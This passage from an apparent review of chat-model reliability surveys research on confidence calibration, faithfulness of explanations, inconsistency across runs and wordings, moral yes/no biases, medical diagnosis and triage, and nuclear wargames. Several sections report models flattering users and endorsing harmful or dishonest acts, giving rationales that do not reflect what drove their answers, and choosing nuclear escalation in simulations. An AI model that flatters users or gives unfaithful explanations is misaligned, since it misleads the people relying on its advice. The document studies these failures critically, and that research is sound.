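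In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and then try to settle them. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had stated 50% for every conjecture. The way the conjectures were selected probably affected this result too, because the list would include many problems that the model overrated and none that it underrated to below 50%. The model also had to predict the result of work it had not yet done, which is a different task from rating a finished answer.

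The forecasts were still useful for choosing where to start. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures that it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do better to follow its ranking than to pick at random, but should not expect a 75% success rate.

### What people infer from an explanation

These percentages don't help a user who sees only prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. The 301 US participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer to each, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated internal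 confidence from token probabilities, using the P(True) method for the trivia.

When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right, particularly on the multiple-choice questions. They could also hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6 for all three models, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The explanations therefore left out information about likely errors that was present in the models' computations.

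In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People trusted the answer more when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version, a difference that could be due to chance.

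Participants' estimates rose as the wording went from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings for explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, the estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants did not know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

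The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People would probably look less overconfident on an ordinary mix of questions. The models are also old, and most participants knew less about their questions than a doctor knows about pneumonia. But expertise may help less than expected. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were no better calibrated than the others, with an ECE of about 29 points in both groups.

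### Whether a rationale shows what produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that determined the answer. Steyvers and colleagues had each model choose an answer first and explain it in response to a second prompt, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice. They suggest that once an answer is in the text, a model tends to continue with words that make the answer look right. They also suggest that post-training makes explanations too convincing because people prefer long, detailed ones. Their experiments did not test either idea.

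In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 changed its rationale while its answer stayed the same. It had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When the prompt told it to be sure, it explained that carts stuck together share a final velocity. When the prompt told it to be unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The stated doubt came from the instruction about tone. GPT-4o did much the same when it explained opposite verdicts on one radiology report.

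Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, so it is more informative than an explanation added afterwards, but it can still be incomplete. For the six radiology reports on which GPT-4o followed the doctor's supposed reading, a rationale that mentioned only the scan would have left out the deciding factor, which was that reading.

The doctor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If a chat model says it would admit the man because of his low blood pressure, she can give it the same case with normal blood pressure. If it still recommends admission, its recommendation did not depend on low blood pressure alone, although that may have been one of several sufficient reasons. A rationale can be useful even if it does not reflect how the model reached its recommendation, because she can check its facts and judge whether they support admission.

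### Usable information about errors

Models contain more information about their own errors than their replies convey, as the tests of token probabilities and of the abstention classifier showed.

Models also fail to act on the confidence they state. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers on three sets of questions. The models' stated confidence and its calibration stayed about the same, as they should, because a penalty does not change how likely an answer is to be right. But the models did not abstain when their confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty. A user who gets a well-calibrated percentage can apply her own threshold instead of leaving that decision to the model.

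Further training can make the information easier to use. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports results for a small Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning. Training it on examples of correct answers and of judgements about its own answers reduced its ECE to 3.4 points, with an AUC of 0.88. More reinforcement learning on the same data left the ECE at 13.5 points. Reinforcement learning with a different reward can help, however. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025), rewarding a model according to its own token probabilities improved calibration on maths and multiple-choice questions without reducing accuracy.

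Terven and colleagues left the answering model, the open model Qwen3-14B, unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. They trained the selector on 8,000 answers that software had marked right or wrong. They compared it with a simple filter based on the model's P(True) score, which they had calibrated on 500 other questions. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, averaged over two thresholds, the filter showed about 16 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, and the selector showed about 26 right and 4 wrong.

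The selector's advantage only partly carried over to a second set of factual questions, NQ-Open. It still scored better than the filter, but worse than a system that always abstained, because it showed too many wrong answers for the penalties the researchers had set. A hospital that trained a selector on exam questions would therefore have to test it again on the questions its doctors ask.

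## Answers that change with the wording, the user's opinion and the run

Suppose the emergency doctor asks a chat model whether to admit the man with pneumonia, and it recommends admission. A colleague describes the same patient to the same model, and it recommends sending him home. Random token selection could make the replies differ even if the two messages were identical. The colleague may also have worded the question differently or mentioned his own opinion. These causes need different remedies, and the doctors cannot tell from one pair of replies which of them caused the difference.

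### One question in several forms

The doctor could separate the causes by sending the same case in several forms.

| What she sends | What changes | What a consistent model would do |
|---|---|---|
| "Should I admit him?", many times | Nothing | Recommend the same thing every time |
| "Should I send him home?" | The wording | Answer "no" if it answered "yes" to the first question |
| "Should I (A) admit him or (B) send him home?", then with the options swapped | The order | Choose the same action under its new letter |
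| "I think he can go home. Should I admit him?", then "I think he needs a bed. Should I admit him?" | Her stated opinion | Change its answer only as far as her opinion is evidence about the patient |

She would have to send each version of the question many times to tell whether the wording affects the answer. Suppose the model recommends admission in 80% of its replies with either wording. The wording then has no effect, but if she sent each version once, the two replies would still contradict each other 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If she sent each version 100 times and got 80 recommendations to admit with the first and 50 with the second, random sampling would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

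The effect of an opinion is harder to judge. GPT-4o was not necessarily wrong to follow the doctor's supposed reading of some embolism reports, because a doctor who has read a scan knows something about it. Sycophancy means agreeing at the expense of accuracy, so to demonstrate it, researchers need questions with known answers or opinions from people with no special knowledge.

### Variation between runs

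*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the answers two OpenAI models gave when asked 1,000 times whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7% of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer otherwise. Two people who each asked once would have received opposite advice about a quarter of the time. o1-mini was consistent on this question, answering "yes" 99.2% of the time, but not on a closely related one. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, it answered "yes" 40% of the time and "no" 19% of the time, and refused to answer 33% of the time.

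*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on easy tasks that, unlike such dilemmas, have an agreed answer. One example is counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote four versions of each of 136 tasks, changing names, layout or the order of clauses but not the logic. They ran each version six times on 18 models. From these runs they estimated how often a model that answered each version of a task four times would get all 16 answers right.

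If *c* of the six runs on a version were correct, the chance that four runs drawn at random from the six are all correct is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This chance is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The score for a task is the product of these chances over its four versions, so a single wrong answer among the 24 runs lowers the score from 1 to 1/3.

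| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but got all 16 answers right on only 86% of tasks on average. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly and at random, it would have got all 16 right on only 70% of tasks (0.978 to the power of 16). It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few versions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from versions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half from versions that it got right only sometimes. Asking the same question again can reveal only the second kind of error.

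Rewording the question can expose some errors of the first kind. When one of the 12 best models made errors on a task, those errors were usually all in one of the task's four versions. So a model that handles one pneumonia case correctly may still fail on a nearly identical one.

These figures probably overstate how inconsistent the models are on ordinary questions. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers were misreadings of pictures. On tasks without pictures, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time. The study also does not show that models are less consistent than people, because the four people tested each answered only one version of each task, once, and did not have to get 16 answers right. Of their answers, 90.8% were right, even though the researchers had dropped every task that fewer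 than three of the four solved.

People's decisions vary a great deal, and psychologists call this variation noise. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o and two versions of Claude in a simulated auction. Each seller set a minimum price between 0 and 100 in each of 60 rounds. The standard deviation of these prices was 23.3 for people and 7.6 to 11.7 for the models, although both made about the same profit. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the models' prices were almost identical across runs, and the temperature setting made little difference.

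That seems to conflict with the trolley results. The likely explanation is that random sampling matters most when a model is close to a tie between two answers, and sellers who see their profit after every round are rarely that close. The models also reacted more sharply than people to small changes in the scenario, according to *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of the auction study from Nanyang Technological University, one of the researchers' universities.

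Low noise has a drawback when many people consult the same model. When ten doctors judge a case independently, their mistakes will differ somewhat, so a second opinion has a fair chance of catching one. But if they all describe the case to one model in similar words, they may all get the same wrong answer.

### Wording and order

Chat models tend to contradict themselves by answering "no" to both a question and its opposite. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The contradiction is to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

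*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 American adults on 22 dilemmas. People often judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias, and the models did so more strongly. In a second experiment, with 474 people, most models also leaned towards answering "no" however the researchers worded the question, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

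A third experiment, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media reported that the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. In questions about helping others, people chose the unselfish option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but over 99% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

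The researchers then compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained for chat had both biases and the pretrained-only version had neither, so post-training probably introduced them, at least in this family of models. Maier acknowledged in an interview that the researchers did not test whether the biased advice changes anyone's decision (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

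In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from 218 pairs of dilemmas. They illustrate the problem with a patient who may need surgery. In one version the question is whether to arrange the operation, and in the other it is whether to cancel an operation already scheduled. A model that answers "no" both times recommends opposite treatment for the same patient.

Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, answered "no" to both versions of 55% of the dilemmas, and GPT-4o-mini did so for 45%. Random answers would give "no" twice in 25% of pairs and "yes" twice in another 25%, but Gemma answered "yes" twice in only 1%. A model with a low rate of omission bias can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of double "no" answers, at 6%, but it answered "yes" twice in 23% of pairs. It therefore contradicted itself in about 29% of pairs, compared with 16% for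 Llama 3.1 70B.

Asking the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias but sometimes led to more double "yes" answers. The researchers had selected dilemmas likely to reveal the bias. Its average rate was 30% on those dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of all the dilemmas they had prepared.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral views could not be upheld.

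Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several wording effects in ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million replies. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed it, with "yes" printed before "no" in half the prompts and after it in the rest. A bias of 0 means the model's judgement was the same for both questions, and −1 means it always answered "no". If *d*₁ is the bias with "yes" first and *d*₂ the bias with "no" first, the effect of the word is (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2 and the effect of its position is (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2.

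Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a tendency to pick the second option accounted for the other −0.21. With "no" first, the bias was therefore −0.49. A researcher who used only one order would have badly misjudged the size of the bias.

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced their order, the model tended to affirm what the question proposed, whether that was approval or opposition, with a strength of 0.42 on the same scale. A bias against the word "yes" had probably hidden this tendency in the ordinary yes/no format. All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one such bias, although all were small for Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

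Huang also found a partial remedy, which is to have models state their decision in free text and a second model classify it. Classifiers from two companies agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions largely matched ratings that the deciding models had given on numerical scales. So the doctor would do better to ask the model what it would do with the patient than to ask whether she should admit him. This removes the effect of the answer format, but not the effect of how she describes the case, which Huang kept constant.

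In the brain haemorrhage study, the wording of the prompt could also change the stated risk. Psychological biases can affect models' medical recommendations as well. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which these biases were often larger in models than in practising doctors.

A biased model can still help people overcome their own biases. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 3,793 British and American adults faced four scenarios designed to trigger known errors, such as spending more on a failing project because of the money already spent. AI advice could reduce these errors, but the effect depended on the kind of error and how the tool presented its advice.

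### How preference training can produce sycophancy

To train a chat model on people's preferences between answers, developers often first train a second model to score answers, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. Suppose A and B are equally accurate, but A agrees with the user and people choose it 60% of the time. The difference between the scores is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

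The developer next trains the chat model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). For β = 0.1 the odds rise 58-fold, which would take a model from agreeing half the time to agreeing 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and developers can also reward accuracy, but the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can make the model agree much more often.

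People do seem to prefer flattering replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that participants rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response published in *Science*, calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of rewards based on user preference, but notes that questions about the study's methods remain. The ratings show that developers have an incentive to produce flattering models. Because the researchers did not train models on different rewards, the study does not measure how much of current models' sycophancy comes from that incentive.

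### How often models endorse what users did

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. They report that models did this 48% more often than people when responding to requests for personal advice, where people did it 39% of the time. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had voted that each of these posters had, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models endorsed the user's actions 47% of the time on 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts.

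In one post on the forum, described by The Decoder, a user asked whether it was wrong to have hung a bag of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The headline result is that models endorse users' actions "49% more often than humans". This must mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero is undefined. The rates also exclude replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements and endorsed roughly a tenth of all 6,560.

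The main objection is to the Reddit comparison, where the human rate is zero because the researchers selected posts on which the community had already found against the poster. A model that chose sides at random would endorse the poster in about half of these cases, so the 51% could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery. Reddit users may also be harsher than a typical friend or adviser. The researchers acknowledge that the forum may have its own norms, and report that their result held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead. This check addresses the concern about Reddit's norms better than the concern about how they selected the posts.

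### What flattering replies do to people

The experiments with people depend less on Reddit. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or critical chat model over eight rounds of messages. The table gives the effect of flattery relative to criticism.

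| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where belief in being right rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. Neither the reply's tone nor its label significantly affected these two outcomes. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. In the first and third experiments, those who got flattering replies were also 13% more willing to use the system again.

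None of the experiments had a neutral group, so the gap could come from criticism making people more apologetic as well as from flattery making them more stubborn. The researchers left one out because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. They mostly measured intentions straight after the conversation. They came closest to measuring behaviour when they had participants write a letter to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

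The emergency doctor would do better to describe the case before she gives her own view, or to leave her view out. Leaving it out deprives the model of any useful information in her judgement, but she can still use that judgement when she reads the reply.

### Simulated military crises

Governments are beginning to use chat models in defence and diplomatic work. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models may still influence the analysis and options officials see. In wargames from 2024, models often escalated conflicts, and in one game they were more aggressive than national security experts.

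In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from a list of actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

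GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. Payne points out that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. There were also few games. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, but only because random accidents in the simulation made a chosen action more severe.

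In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used simpler questions but far more of them. They gave eight models 151 scenarios and varied which country the model was advising and how the prompt described the danger. Each model answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, and to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

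ERNIE 4.5 chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% of its replies and GLM-4.7 in 23%, nearly always the threat. All five replies agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. The researchers shuffled the options before each run, so these disagreements combine the effects of sampling and order. Order probably had little effect, because models chose the option in each of the five positions 17% to 23% of the time.

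The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the description of the danger did. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of replies when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Adding that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change it significantly for the other five models. The differences between countries may be justified, because nuclear doctrines differ. When advising China, for example, models sometimes cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

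A hospital can check a mortality score by counting how many patients with a stated risk of 12% died. Nobody can check advice on nuclear crises this way, because such crises are rare, no two are alike, and we cannot know what would have happened if a leader had chosen differently. Jensen and colleagues do not mark any answer as correct or compare the answers with those of human experts. Researchers can check whether a model's advice is consistent, but consistency does not show that the advice is good. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its replies.

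A simulation also differs from real advice in ways that could push the results in either direction. A model playing a leader in a game may produce moves that its training texts associate with games and thrillers, and might respond differently to an official who asked for an analysis. A fixed list of options can also exclude what the model would otherwise have recommended. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, models chose it in 14 of 24 replies about arms control. In all 14, the models proposed cooperating on certain conditions, whereas the original prompts had let them choose only between cooperating and refusing. Neither study included officials receiving advice, so neither can show how often a model's recommendation would change what a government does.

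## Medical advice from the model alone and with a member of the public

Medical advice is easier to check than advice on a nuclear crisis, because researchers can compare it with a confirmed diagnosis or with a plan that several doctors support. Many researchers have tested models this way on complete written cases, but fewer have tested what happens when a member of the public has to describe the problem and interpret the reply.

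### Diagnosing hard cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the best-known recent result in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. The evaluation used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which describes an earlier version, explains that the doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A "gatekeeper" model has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. The evaluation records the accuracy of the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests.

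Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents rather than a single chat model. The agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the possible diagnoses. The system got 83% of the cases right. *의사보다 낫네* (박, 2026) reports that general practitioners and general internists got 36% right with textbooks and internet search and 22% without them. On more typical cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO got 80% right and doctors got 47%.

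The comparison on the hardest cases probably overstates the benefit to a patient, because hospitals usually refer such cases to specialists or a team, and no specialists took part. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) makes this point and reports that much of the system's accuracy came from the underlying models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. Someone who uses one of those models directly may therefore get much of the benefit. But the gatekeeper answers every question accurately and in medical terms, which a sick person at home can't do. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

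The gap was smaller in another study of emergency diagnosis. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model given patients' profiles and histories made a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

Models do less well at an earlier step, the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms). In April 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues published a test of 21 models in *JAMA Network Open*. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but poorer at producing the list, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). This is compatible with Microsoft's result, because Microsoft scored only the final diagnosis. A poor list can still harm a patient. If a model omits a lung clot from the list for the man with pneumonia, his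 doctor may never order the scan that would reveal it.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

A correct diagnosis also does not guarantee a safe plan. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' plans could cause harm, starting from 100 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers changed details to protect patients' privacy, then listed the actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in all. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9.

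An action rated 7 or more should be in a good plan, so leaving it out is an omission. An action rated 3 or less should not be in a plan, so recommending it is a wrong action. Ratings of 1 and 9 mark the errors with the most serious consequences, and the researchers counted an error as severe only if all three doctors did. A language model compared each plan with the rated list, and it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another.

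The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that use retrieval, with tests running until June 2026. Each system made a potentially severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. In one case where a system could recommend a wrong action, a woman with advanced skin cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and contacting her oncologist, but Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the dose cautiously, along with other drugs to prevent a reaction.

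Wu and colleagues compared these rates with doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better than that, which matters where patients wait months for a specialist. But the 37% also means that only 37 of the 100 cases contained an action that all three doctors considered vital, so in the other 63 a model could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. If about 80% of the cases where the worst model made a severe error involved omissions, it left out something vital in roughly 20 of those 37 cases, or more than half.

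These rates depend on strict grading. The grader often counted an action as missing if the model had implied it but not stated it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor reading the plan would supply many of these steps, but a patient acting alone might not know that anything was missing.

The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, so commercial products may well do better than the retrieval system that Kim and colleagues built. But retrieval may not be the reason. An instruction to give complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because their makers had already written careful instructions. All the systems did worse when the researchers altered details that should not have changed the advice, such as a past illness.

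### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for health questions, on 7 January 2026, partly to advise people how soon to see a clinician. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing whether it sends people to the right level of care, a task known as triage (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They submitted each of these 60 vignettes in 16 forms, covering every combination of two races, two genders, the presence or absence of an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and the presence or absence of a friend or relative who played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the 960 prompts with one of four letters:

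- A: stay at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three doctors had set the correct answers, using published guidelines.

In the main result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' own institution, describes this as more than half of the cases that physicians thought required emergency care.

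The published peer-review file shows that this figure comes from 33 wrong answers out of 64, and that the 64 answers came from only four vignettes about two conditions. The model was wrong in 28 of 32 answers about worsening asthma and five of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. One reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations barely changed the triage advice, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests. By the same reasoning, the 64 emergency answers give little more information than four would.

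After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health answered all 128 prompts about them correctly. Including these prompts would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, but that rate would depend on the choice of cases just as much as the original one. The researchers ran the extra prompts on 27 January, and OpenAI may have changed the model by then.

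The asthma failure is still worrying, because ChatGPT Health had the relevant information. In one reply it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but then treated the case as less than an emergency, noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. A reader with medical training might notice the contradiction, but most patients would probably follow the advice.

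ChatGPT Health also made the opposite mistake of not advising patients to stay at home when they safely could. In clear cases of this kind, 95% of its responses gave the correct advice when the prompt included measurements, but only 34% did when it left them out. People at home rarely have blood test results, so the lower figure is probably closer to what they would experience.

### What playing symptoms down did

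The study also reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of a friend or relative playing down the symptoms. This figure applies only to the 30 borderline vignettes, for which the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring answers. In the clear cases, playing down the symptoms had no significant effect on the advice.

In the borderline cases, the advice shifted from its baseline in 3.3% of responses without the reassurance and 13.3% with it, or about 8 and 32 responses out of 240 each. Those percentages give an odds ratio of

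(0.133/0.867) / (0.033/0.967) ≈ 4.5.

The published ratio is higher, probably because the researchers' statistical model accounted for differences between vignettes. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, which is the more dangerous direction, and 19 were towards more urgent care. Only three of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level of care that the doctors considered safe. The reassurance made the advice less stable, but there is little evidence here that it made the advice unsafe.

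The results on suicide risk are more troubling. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line number below its reply. The researchers tested seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts, each with and without measurements. The banner appeared for only four of these 14 vignettes, and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results but in none of the 16 with normal results, although such results don't show whether a patient is at risk of suicide.

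Ramaswamy and colleagues call the pattern "inverted" because the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Comparing one scenario with three is not enough to establish a reversal, and they report no systematic relationship with severity. Their evidence that the banner was unreliable is much stronger.

Stated confidence would not have helped users spot the triage errors. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when its triage was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each vignette. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they under-triaged a psychiatric emergency.

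### Whether the test's format caused the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions, which real users don't do. A reviewer objected that forced choices might not represent normal use, and the researchers acknowledged this limitation.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They first wrote their own asthma case and asked each of five models about it 25 times with lettered options and 25 times without them. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department only four times when it had to pick a letter, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of its lettered answers and in all 25 of its free-text answers. Two Claude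 models recommended it every time in both formats.

The researchers' next test found the opposite of this result, which had seemed to show that forcing models to answer with a letter hides good advice. They gave six models the 60 original vignettes, without the 16 variations, both in the original wording and rewritten as a patient might put them, and asked for either a letter or a normal reply.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
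|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The emergency column again covers only the four vignettes on asthma and ketoacidosis. On these, the models looked safer when they had to answer with a letter than when they answered in free text. One reason is that their free-text advice often depended on a check the patient still had to make. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, they typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, to see someone today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. Two language models graded the replies, and they often counted this advice as C because they scored the main recommendation and ignored the conditions. Every free-text reply that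 counted as under-triage was a C, and none advised waiting longer.

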